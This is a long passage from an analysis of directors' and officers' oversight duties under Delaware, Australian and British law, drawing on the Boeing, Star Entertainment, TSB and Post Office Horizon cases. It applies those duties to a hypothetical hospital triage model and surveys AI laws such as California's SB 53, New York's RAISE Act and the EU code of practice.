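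The Supreme Court had held only that Marchand's allegations, if true, could support a finding that Blue Bell's directors acted in bad faith. The trial did not begin until February 2026, after Marchand had died and his estate had taken over the case. Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed food-safety and sanitation inspection reports (Kay, 2026, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*). But two days later, the company's vice president of operations testified that tests in 2011 had found possible listeria, and that the chief executive at the time had stopped further testing and sent the ice cream out for sale (Kay, 2026, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*).

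The trial ended in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though testimony about the company's reporting system had caused surprise in court. No decision had appeared by early December 2026. Bloomberg Law calls this the first Caremark trial, but Yehonatan Shiman notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a claim against Meta's directors and officers had already gone to trial in July 2025. That case settled for $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). In the doctrine's 30 years, judges have given very little guidance on what evidence proves bad faith.

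### McDonald's and the duty of officers

In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers owe an oversight duty too. McDonald's shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources over sexual harassment there. This duty normally covers the part of the business the officer runs. At the hospital group, a chief medical officer would have to try in good faith to learn about missed emergencies, and would have to report red flags to the chief executive or the board.

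The court later dismissed the McDonald's case because the board had tried to improve the company's workplace culture. When shareholders sue an officer, the claim belongs to the company, so if most directors can judge it impartially, the board decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder could have strong evidence against the chief medical officer and still lose because the directors had done nothing wrong.

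### Two Boeing cases, one judge

In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued the board, and in September 2021 Morgan Zurn, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, allowed their oversight claim to proceed. According to law firm Debevoise's commentary *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the claim survived because no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and the directors received no regular safety reports.

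The parties settled that November for $237.5 million, payable to Boeing, and the company agreed to rebuild its oversight. It created a safety committee of independent directors and an internal safety organisation that reported to the committee. It promised that at least three directors would have experience of aviation, engineering or product safety, and it separated the jobs of chair and chief executive.

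On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 15,000 feet. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with faulty rivets, and workers at Boeing's factory had removed the bolts to open the plug and replace the rivets. None of the people on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. They closed this one without the bolts and didn't record removing them, and nobody inspected the work.

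Shareholders sued again, and the case went to the same judge, Zurn, who had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court but sat in the Court of Chancery for this case. Zurn dismissed it on 13 August 2026 in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026).

The shareholders could no longer say that the board had no reporting system. The board's safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed safety at every meeting. Zurn's opinion describes how information reached the directors.

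| Report | What it told the directors |
|---|---|
| Risk register | Data on safety and quality risks, such as poor record-keeping and debris left inside aircraft, with progress on reducing them |
| In-service safety report | Recent incidents, their causes and Boeing's response. Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant events within 24 hours of learning of them, or as soon as reasonably practicable |
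| Safety system update | How the safety management system was developing, including Speak Up, a channel for employees to raise concerns confidentially |
| Special attention report | Problems that needed the committee's attention, such as the amount of work that had to be redone, and what managers were doing about them |
| Annual compliance report | The main legal risks and the work to reduce them, for the audit committee |

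The committee also met within a day of the accident, and some members planned to join an inspection of the factory, which took place on 18 January.

### Why Boeing's warnings were not red flags

The shareholders filled 95 pages of their complaint with material from these reports and argued that nearly every update about manufacturing risks was a red flag. Zurn set a much stricter test. A red flag must reach the directors and warn them that the company is breaking the law or heading for disaster. The need to act must be so clear that ignoring the warning implies a conscious disregard of duty. The warning must also concern misconduct similar to what later caused the harm.

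Many of the reports described ordinary business risks. After the pandemic, Boeing had an inexperienced workforce, its suppliers sent it defective parts, and delays meant workers sometimes did jobs out of sequence on the production line. Delaware judges give directors wide freedom in handling such risks, but no freedom to let the company knowingly break the law. Zurn thought regular updates about general risks could be a sign that the reporting system was working.

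The directors had also received reports of debris in aircraft, unapproved parts, poor control of tools and alleged retaliation against staff who did certification work. Any of these might one day endanger an aircraft, but the shareholders had not alleged facts showing that they contributed to the blowout.

The reports about "stamping" are harder to dismiss. Factory workers use a stamp to certify that they have completed a required step, and Boeing knew that some of these certifications were wrong. Managers told the directors that the problem had stayed steady from 2021 to 2023 and that their efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. The efforts they listed included investigating the causes, introducing compulsory training and simplifying the instructions. Zurn concluded that management was working through the problem and that the reports did not require the board to step in.

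The warning closest to the accident concerned records of removed parts. Boeing is supposed to document when workers take out a part and replace it, but nobody did so for the door plug. The directors received annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 showing that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action. The shareholders argued that these letters and notices concerned removal records, citing a later plea agreement that mentioned FAA actions on the subject. Zurn held that the shareholders had not shown that the directors knew what the letters and notices were about.

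The opinion leaves unclear whether any director asked. A director who asked might have learned of a weakness very similar to the one that caused the blowout, and that knowledge would have given the shareholders more evidence of bad faith. Directors do not benefit from deliberate ignorance under Delaware law, but a shareholder would have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

The shareholders also argued that Boeing had set production targets it could not meet safely or legally. Zurn pointed out that the company had postponed its targets when problems arose. In April 2022 managers forecast that monthly production of the 737 MAX would reach 38 by the end of the year, but by December they had pushed the date back to mid-2023. A laboratory's directors might be able to answer a similar claim about an AI model's release date by showing that they had postponed releases when tests went badly.

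Zurn ruled on the written complaint, without hearing witnesses. At this stage a judge draws reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour and can read the board papers they rely on. The decision therefore does not establish that Boeing's board oversaw safety well. After the accident the FAA identified 97 alleged breaches of its rules, and the accident investigators described the manufacturing problems as systemic. The 2021 decision was also a ruling on the complaint, so it did not establish that the earlier board had acted in bad faith.

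Law firms disagree about how much the 2026 decision changes. Yim and colleagues think it takes a narrower view of liability than some other recent rulings, while Debevoise says it clarifies the existing standard. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, also see it as consistent with earlier law, but their firm represented Boeing and the other defendants.

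Yim and colleagues contrast the decision with a 2025 ruling about Regions Bank. The bank's board knew about an illegal practice but took a year and a half to end it while looking for a way to replace the revenue. The judge let the claim proceed even though the directors had not ignored the problem. Claims that directors of Cencora, a drug distributor, had deliberately ignored suspiciously large opioid shipments also went forward, and the case settled for $111 million. In both cases the shareholders alleged that the directors had tolerated illegal conduct, which is much easier to present as bad faith than slow progress on quality is.

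### Does reporting protect patients or directors?

A sceptic could say that Boeing's directors learned in 2021 to keep better records. The claim against the board without regular safety reports settled for $237.5 million, while the board that received hundreds of pages won, even though an aircraft had left the factory without four bolts and the stamping problem had not improved. Debevoise's advice to companies could strengthen that suspicion. The firm notes that recording each risk with its diagnosis, owner and response helped show that Boeing's oversight system was working, but a company could record all of this without changing anything in its factory.

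I would put part of this down to bad luck in choosing examples, because one accident cannot show how many others the reports prevented.

The reports did affect some decisions. Managers delayed production increases, and in October 2023 the board approved investing $100 million in Spirit, the struggling supplier. Nobody can tell from the opinion whether the factory became safer as a result. Comparing the 346 deaths with the eight minor injuries does not show this either, because the accidents had different causes.

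The sceptic is right that a thick file is better evidence of the directors' good faith than of the product's safety. But if shareholders could use every frank report as proof of disloyalty, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports and managers a reason to tone them down, which would be worse for passengers.

Defenders of the doctrine can also reply that it exists to enforce directors' loyalty to the company, and that other laws protect the public. After the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft, audited the company and effectively capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, none of which shareholders could have done. But those measures applied to Boeing, not to its directors personally. Under a law like New Zealand's, a prosecutor could use the same stamping reports to ask whether a reasonable officer would have accepted two years without improvement.

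The reply is persuasive for aircraft because a regulator can ground them. It is weaker for an AI model if no regulator has comparable power over it, because the board could satisfy its duty of loyalty while nobody else checked whether the model was safe.

### How the duty might apply to AI

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by 14 May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* likewise found no final decision on failures of AI governance. No later ruling had emerged by early December, so any account of how the duty of oversight applies to AI is an inference from other cases.

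Delaware judges have no fixed test for which risks are mission-critical. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that an oversight claim could succeed where AI is the essence of a company's business, is central to its operations, or supports them in a high-risk area. AI is the essence of the business for a laboratory that builds advanced models, while a hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients is an example of AI supporting operations in a high-risk area.

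Directors may not be liable for failing to oversee a mission-critical risk if it is a business risk rather than a legal one. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, over a major cyberattack on the company. The judge reasoned that, unless a statute or regulation says otherwise, how much effort to put into stopping criminals is a business judgement. He noted that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might. An AI laboratory's directors could make the same argument if its model caused serious harm but the company had broken no specific law.

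The hospital group's case would depend largely on what the board had heard. If the board approved the triage model and never arranged to receive any information about patient safety, a shareholder could rely on *Marchand*. If the directors instead learned that the model ranked 2% of emergencies as routine last year (400 patients, on the invented figures) and that the supplier was working on a correction, those errors might well count as a general risk under active management on Zurn's reasoning. The directors would be in more danger if a regulator told them that using the model without a nurse's review was illegal and they continued to do so for a year to save money, which would look more like the Regions Bank case.

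An opaque model also makes it harder to tell whether a warning concerned the same problem that later caused harm. Suppose the directors had heard that the model missed patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it then missed the man with asthma. The shareholder would say that the model had ranked both emergencies as routine, while the directors would say that the earlier warning concerned a different illness. The supplier's engineers might not be able to tell whether the two errors had the same cause.

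### Claims over AI training data

Shareholders have begun to sue over AI, but the recent cases concern how companies obtained their training data. AI Law Wiki's *Adobe Shareholder Derivative Suit 2026* describes an April 2026 case against Adobe's leaders as the first derivative action over training on copyrighted works. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports similar claims against Apple's directors and executives.

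Phil Rosen, the plaintiff in the Apple case, filed another suit on 11 November 2026 over Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Rosen v. Pichai* is before a federal court in California. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, describes the 74-page complaint against 13 directors and executives, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen alleges that they let Google build its AI business on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while telling investors that its AI was responsible. He also alleges that the board ignored red flags about this conduct, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

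Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion buying back shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because investors did not know about the legal risk. He wants damages for the company, the return of executives' pay, and changes to how the board oversees compliance with copyright and biometric privacy law. By late November, no court had tested the allegations and Alphabet had not responded.

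Rosen accuses Alphabet's leaders of adopting an unlawful business strategy, so his case resembles the claim against Massey more than the one against Blue Bell. He can allege that the company broke specific copyright and privacy laws. A shareholder suing over emergencies that a triage model missed might have no comparable statute to cite.

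## When directors may rely on managers, experts and suppliers

Directors accused of failing to oversee a risk usually answer that someone competent told them it was under control. This is often a good answer, because directors have to rely on others for work they cannot do themselves. The directors of a hospital group, for example, cannot test a triage model. Company law in Australia and Delaware protects directors who rely on other people, but only if they meet certain conditions, and some of these are harder to meet when the model is opaque.

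### What the two statutes require

Section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act applies when someone accuses a director of breaching a general duty under company law, such as the duty of care and diligence in section 180. Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law serves a similar purpose.

| | Section 189 (Australia) | Section 141(e) (Delaware) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a director may rely on | An employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent on the subject; a professional adviser or expert, on matters the director reasonably believes are within their competence; another director or officer, or a committee the director does not sit on, on matters within their authority | The company's records; its officers, employees and board committees; anyone else, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's professional or expert competence,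 if the company chose them with reasonable care |
| What the director must do | Rely in good faith, after making an independent assessment of the information or advice that takes account of the director's knowledge of the company and the complexity of its structure and operations | Rely in good faith |
| What the director gains | The court presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless someone proves otherwise | Full protection |

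Australian law presumes that a director's reliance on advice was reasonable if the director met every condition, but the other side can rebut this by proving that there was good reason to doubt the advice. A director who missed a condition can still try to persuade the court that the reliance was reasonable. *Star Entertainment Group judgment* (Linwood, 2026) explains that directors need not verify what managers tell them unless they have good reason to doubt it, and that they must probe harder as a risk grows.

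In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court listed ways a shareholder can defeat a board's reliance on an expert. The shareholder can show that the directors did not actually rely on the expert, did not rely in good faith, could not reasonably have thought the subject was within the expert's competence, or were at fault for a careless choice of expert. Reliance also fails if the board overlooked something so obvious that overlooking it was grossly negligent, whatever the expert said.

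The adviser must also know something about the subject. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors approved the sale of their company after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who did not know the essential terms of the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the talk had too little substance to count as a report they could rely on. A hospital's chief medical officer who has read only the supplier's brochure would be a similarly weak source on the triage model's safety.

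Australia's statute ties the required independent assessment to what the director knows about the company, so a director can make one even when the model is opaque. A director who cannot judge the model's weights can still notice that the supplier tested it in hospitals with twice as many nurses as the company's own, or that the test left out patients too breathless to answer questions.

The supplier is an awkward adviser to rely on under both statutes, because it knows more about the model than anyone else but little about how the hospital's nurses work at night, and it wants the sale. Both statutes protect only directors, so they don't cover a chief medical officer who is not on the board. Section 189 also doesn't apply to a prosecution under workplace safety law. The judge in Tony Gibson's appeal held that an assurance needs a proper basis under that law.

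### The casino executives who did not tell the board

In December 2022 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the companies regulator, sued 11 current and former directors and officers of the casino operator Star Entertainment Group. Linwood calls it the first time ASIC had pursued a whole board over a non-financial risk. Unlike a shareholder suing in Delaware, ASIC did not have to show bad faith and alleged only a lack of care and diligence.

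The main risk was money laundering through junkets, businesses that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. Star's largest junket was Suncity, run by Alvin Chau. According to ASIC's *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Star decision* (2026) sets out what Star's executives knew. In May 2018 the accounting firm KPMG rated Star's money-laundering risk as high and found that the company had no documented method for assessing the risk from junkets. That month the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, received an email saying that people were exchanging large amounts of cash for chips in Salon 95, Suncity's private gaming room. Paula Martin, the general counsel and company secretary, later received the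 email and visited the room. In June 2019 she received a report in which the Hong Kong Jockey Club linked Suncity to several criminal enterprises.

The board saw only summaries of KPMG's reports, and the summaries omitted key findings. Martin never gave the board the Jockey Club report. When newspapers alleged that organised crime was operating through junkets at the rival casino company Crown, Star's directors asked for more information. A member of Martin's team drafted a board paper that discussed Suncity and Chau, but Martin removed that material.

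The executives also mishandled the misuse of bank cards. China UnionPay did not allow customers to use its cards to withdraw money for gambling, but Star's customers were doing so at National Australia Bank cash machines. When the bank asked what the money was for, Star described hotels, restaurants and entertainment. Lee (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, records that Martin approved an email to this effect in November 2019, knowing it was false. Bekier learned of a warning letter from the bank and did not look into it.

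Justice Michael Lee gave judgment on liability on 5 March 2026. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) reports that he found Bekier had breached his duty in four of the seven instances ASIC alleged, and Martin in all three alleged against her. Martin had argued that she answered only to the chief executive, who should have told the board himself, and that she did not read emails on which she was merely copied. She also argued that she had to tell the directors only what they had asked for. Lee rejected these arguments, finding that she had a direct line to the chair, knew the directors had not heard about these matters, and should have told them. However, he found that she did not have to recommend that Star drop the junkets.

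Bekier invoked the business judgment rule, which protects directors who make an informed decision in good faith. According to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, the defence failed over the junkets because Bekier said he had not considered the matter, so he had made no decision for the rule to protect. A hospital's chief executive who weighed the triage model's misses against shorter queues, and chose to keep using the model, would have made a decision that the rule could protect.

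In June, Lee ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and disqualified him from managing companies for six years. Martin received a A$400,000 penalty and a seven-year disqualification. ASIC had wanted A$1.3 million from Bekier and A$1.1 million from Martin. Lee said he would have penalised Bekier more heavily if ASIC had not earlier agreed much lighter penalties, of A$180,000 and A$60,000, with two other executives who admitted their breaches.

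Bekier and Martin both filed appeals on 14 July, according to ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*. *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Martin disputes the finding that a reasonable officer in her position must have informed the board. No appeal decision had appeared by early December 2026.

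### Why the non-executives were not liable

ASIC's case against the seven non-executives relied largely on two votes. In November 2017 and February 2018, the board approved, by written resolution, higher credit limits for two long-standing junket operators, Chau and Qin. ASIC argued that the directors should have asked, when they voted, whether Star should deal with the two men at all.

Lee thought it reasonable for the directors to consider only whether the operators could repay the money. A reasonable non-executive would have assumed that managers were still checking the operators' honesty and would raise any serious problem. The directors also had independent grounds for confidence in the system. In December 2016 they had received a report commissioned by the casino regulator that found Star's controls on money laundering through junkets adequate. In 2017 the federal agency that polices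 money laundering had reviewed Star's casinos favourably.

After the November vote, a director asked for more information about Qin, and the directors received a paper on him in their December board pack. An appendix noted a report that Chinese authorities had detained Qin in 2012 over alleged money laundering. The pack was 235 pages long, and the paper did not draw attention to the appendix.

ASIC also had to make two arguments that were hard to reconcile. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* quotes it as saying that the executives had "manifestly let Star's Board down" by withholding information. ASIC also said that the directors should have realised what was happening from the information they had.

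Lee thought parts of ASIC's case relied on hindsight. A director voting on Suncity's credit limit in February 2018 saw a routine request about an old customer, though anyone who knows what emerged later will see a missed chance to ask about crime. Lee therefore judged the directors on what they knew at the time. He also accepted that a director must inquire once facts emerge that would make a prudent director suspicious.

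The directors escaped liability partly because Bekier and Martin had told them so little, so a critic could object with some force that the result rewards boards whose managers keep quiet. But Lee's ruling does not excuse a board that never tried to find out. He tied the result to the way ASIC had framed its claims, and in the penalty judgment he warned against reading it as an endorsement of the board. The minutes showed little sustained questioning, except from a director named Sheppard, who pressed managers about credit.

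The two favourable reviews also distinguish these directors from Gibson, who had several warnings that the port's information was unreliable. A hospital director with a sound independent review of the triage model would be closer to the position of Star's non-executives if no one had reported trouble, and closer to Gibson's if the director had also heard that nurses rarely record missed emergencies.

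According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care*, nobody in the case argued section 189, the provision on reliance. Lee therefore did not have to decide what an independent assessment involves, and the ruling leaves that question open.

### Board papers too long to read

Star's non-executives argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before every meeting, especially when some important papers arrived minutes before it began. Lee sympathised, writing that "no rational person can evaluate all this material meaningfully in the time available". He described directors reading what looks central, skimming the rest and trusting that someone would have flagged anything alarming. He also saw that board packs grow when nobody makes managers summarise. Managers can then put everything in, and the pack protects them as much as it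 informs the board.

Directors cannot use the volume of material they receive as an excuse, because they can decide how much they receive, when it arrives and in what form. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) traces this point to *ASIC v Healey* (2011), in which the judge rejected that excuse. The case is usually called Centro, after the shopping-centre group involved.

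Centro's accounts for 2007 listed about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. They also left out US$1.75 billion of guarantees given after the financial year ended. The directors had relied on the finance team and on the auditors, PwC, who had missed the errors. Justice Middleton accepted that the directors were honest and capable, but he found that they had all breached their duties. The law requires directors themselves to approve the accounts, and these directors knew, or should have known, about the debts and guarantees. They needed no specialist knowledge of accounting standards to see that the accounts did not match. Middleton fined the chief executive A$30,000 and disqualified the chief financial officer for two years. The non-executives received only a formal declaration that they had broken the law.

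The directors in Centro had approved a document that contradicted facts they knew, whereas Star's non-executives didn't know most of the facts that would have alarmed them. The hospital's board could face either situation. If the supplier tells it that the model has never ranked an asthma patient too low, and the directors discussed such a case in March, they can tell without an expert that something is wrong.

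### A supplier's letter at TSB

In 2018, the British bank TSB relied on a supplier's assurance about software when it was moving its customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, had built the platform and would run it with help from dozens of subcontractors.

Before the move, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready. It relied on confirmations from its own suppliers, some of which described what those firms expected or intended to do rather than what they had finished. Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, did not make sure that the bank checked the basis for SABIS's statement or formally reassessed, during the project, whether SABIS could run the platform.

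TSB went ahead in April 2018. The customers' data moved successfully, but the platform failed almost immediately. The failure affected every branch and a large share of the bank's 5.2 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined Abarca £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. The fine would have been £116,600 if he had not settled. TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

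The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB's board, found that SABIS had run some of its performance tests on only one of the platform's two data centres. It also criticised the directors for not asking how postponing the move by about four months could be enough when some of the work was seven months late. A director could have asked this without knowing anything about software.

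### What Post Office directors heard about Horizon

Horizon was the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to British post offices from 1999. When it showed money missing from branches, the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran them responsible and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In 2019 the High Court found that the software had contained errors that could create such shortfalls.

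Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025, covering the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. He found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate. He left who was to blame, including what the board should have done, to a later volume.

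According to evidence given to the Horizon inquiry, the Post Office asked the accounting firm Deloitte in 2014 to review the assurance work on Horizon. Deloitte worked mainly from documents and did not test the system, so the directors could learn from its review whether suitable controls existed on paper, but not whether the branch accounts were right.

Other information did not reach the whole board. In 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that its main expert witness on Horizon, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose errors he knew about. Directors told the inquiry they had not seen this advice. In 2016 the new chair, Tim Parker, received a review of the cases in which another barrister, Jonathan Swift, recommended further investigation. The general counsel advised restricting the review to keep it legally confidential, and Parker did not circulate it to the other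 directors. As at Star, a senior lawyer influenced how much the directors knew.

### Questions to ask about an assurance

At TSB and the Post Office, the people giving assurances had often not examined what they were vouching for. The hospital's directors should therefore ask exactly what their adviser examined. If the supplier says it validated the triage model, they can ask which version it tested, on which patients, and who decided whether each ranking was right. They can also ask whether anyone tested the model with the nurses who will use it, since a model that works well in a laboratory may do little good if nobody has time to read its warnings.

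The directors should then ask what the adviser could not examine. Deloitte could readily have answered this about Horizon. An adviser on the triage model might say that the supplier would not share its training data, or that the tests included few patients with severe asthma. Since nobody can fully inspect an opaque model, an adviser who admits to no gaps has probably misunderstood the question or the model. The directors can still accept the model despite a gap, but they need to know which patients the gap affects and what would protect those patients.

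The directors also need to know who pays the adviser, and what the adviser would lose by saying no. SABIS and TSB had the same parent company, and the Post Office's expert witness worked for the company that supplied Horizon. Neither fact proves the assurances were wrong, and a supplier's engineers may be the only people able to answer some questions. But the board could ask for a second opinion from someone who will be paid the same whether or not the hospital buys the model. Even outside AI auditors may depend for fees and access on the companies they audit. The hospital's own nurses have less reason to defend the product, though they might worry about criticising it if the chief executive likes it.

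Finally, the board should ask the adviser, before the purchase, what result would lead them to withdraw their support. The adviser should be able to name one, such as a run of patients whom the model ranked as routine and who then went to intensive care. If no result would change the adviser's mind, their opinion does not depend on how the model performs. The Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as signs that subpostmasters were dishonest or careless, so evidence that could have exposed faults in Horizon seemed to confirm that the subpostmasters were to blame. A hospital could make the same mistake if it blamed every missed emergency on a nurse who should have overruled the model.

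An experienced supplier will soon learn to answer these questions smoothly, so a director should sometimes ask to see the document behind an answer. The minutes should record both the question and the reply. Lee had to rely heavily on Star's minutes because the non-executives chose not to give evidence, and without such a record a hospital director may struggle to prove years later that they asked good questions. Asking also carries a legal risk, because a worrying answer can become a red flag that the director must follow up, but directors should still ask because following up can protect patients.

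### When AI decides what the board reads

Star's executives filtered the board's information without using AI, but Lee also discussed directors' use of it. Sharry and colleagues call this the first Australian case to consider the use of AI in a boardroom. Lee saw nothing wrong in principle with directors using it to cope with long papers, but he objected to them relying on it privately, without a policy agreed by the board. He also said that it could not replace their own reading and judgement. His remarks do not bind other courts, because the case did not depend on them.

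Directors have a good reason to use AI here. A program asked to find every mention of money laundering in the December 2017 pack would probably have found the note about Qin in the appendix, which a tired director could easily miss. But the director would then have had to act on it. Sharry and colleagues warn that courts and regulators may be able to obtain directors' exchanges with AI tools, so there could be a record showing that a director received a warning from the software and ignored it.

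A director who misses something because an AI summary omitted it may get little help from the reliance statutes. Section 189 lists employees, advisers, officers and committees, and section 141(e) refers to officers, employees, committees and other persons, but a program is none of these. If a manager presents the board with a report written using AI, the directors can argue that they relied on the manager. That argument is stronger if the manager checked the report against the original material, and the directors could ask whether this happened. No court appears to have decided either point.

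Filters lower down in the organisation are harder to notice. Suppose a second AI model sorted the hospital's incident reports and ranked the one about the man with asthma as an ordinary delay. Everyone above it would honestly report what they knew to the board, and a director who read the whole board pack would find nothing wrong.

The board can ask someone to test the second model by reading a random sample of the reports it set aside. If serious cases are rare, a small sample will probably miss them, so the tester should also submit some invented reports of serious harm and see whether they reach a manager. At each meeting, the directors could read a few original reports chosen by someone other than the managers responsible for the triage model. They could also give nurses a way to contact a non-executive directly.

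An AI laboratory has a further problem if it uses its own model to summarise that model's safety tests. A weakness that led the model to fail a test might also lead it to misread the results, and a second copy of the model would probably make the same mistake. Directors would have a better check if people, or at least a model from a different developer, compared the summary with the original test records before the board relied on it.

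## What AI laws and AI companies' own rules put before the board

Safety law and company law oblige directors to make inquiries but don't specify what they should read about an AI model. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Britain and the European Union have passed statutes that require particular documents, and some AI companies have committees or trusts whose job includes overseeing safety. Most of these statutes place duties on the company and barely mention its directors. The British statute, which covers self-driving vehicles, goes furthest, because a named individual could go to prison over what the company tells the government about safety.

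### California's law on the largest developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act, these larger developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance ensures that it follows these processes. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

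The Act does not require the board to approve the framework or a release. A company could leave both to its chief executive and still comply, if it described this arrangement and kept to it. If a large developer breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it, only California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

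Directors may have more to fear now that there is a law their company could break. The SolarWinds directors won in Delaware partly because shareholders could point only to a business risk. A shareholder of an AI laboratory could allege that the directors knew the company was ignoring its published framework and therefore breaking Californian law. Nobody appears to have tested that argument in court.

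The Act mentions directors only in its rules on whistleblowers. A large developer must give staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents a way to report dangers or breaches anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. A manager who passed on only a reassuring summary would probably not be complying, since the directors must receive the reports themselves. This is an improvement on what Star's directors had. But a report filed just after a quarterly update might not reach a director for three months, and the company could release the model in the meantime.

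The Act would do little for the man with asthma. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. On the hospital group's invented figures, a model that missed 1% of emergencies would endanger 200 people a year, but in separate incidents. The Act also defines which models it covers by the computing power used to train them, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall below the threshold. A state department must review this definition by January 2027 and every year after that.

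### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version. Much of its wording matches that of California's law, including the revenue and computing thresholds and the ban on misleading statements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for every violation after the first. It expressly gives private individuals no right to sue.

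A large developer will also have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement names the company's main owners and three people officials can contact. The first is responsible for receiving the state's questions, but the Act does not make that person liable for the answers. The Act also has no equivalent of California's quarterly reports to directors. The board of a company that operates in both states would do well to treat California's rule as its minimum.

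### Europe's code for advanced models

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that could spread widely through society. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

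The safety part of the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers boards in much more detail than either American law. A company can satisfy the code's rule on responsibilities by having a board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversee systemic risk. The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. Someone else, perhaps the head of internal audit, assures the board that the arrangement is adequate.

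This arrangement gives directors more than one source. If the head of research says a model is ready, the committee can ask the chief risk officer and the head of audit whether they agree, and it should worry if they have relied only on the head of research's slides. The code also requires the company's governing body to oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board can easily overlook computing power. Safety testers need the same scarce chips as the researchers building the next model, so testers may have to wait for chips even when the board has approved a generous safety budget.

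A company that signs the code may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable under criteria that it writes and justifies itself. It must explain to the EU's AI Office in a report why it considers the risks acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its justification. Once the model is on the market, the company must also assess at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework, and record any lapses and the reasons for them.

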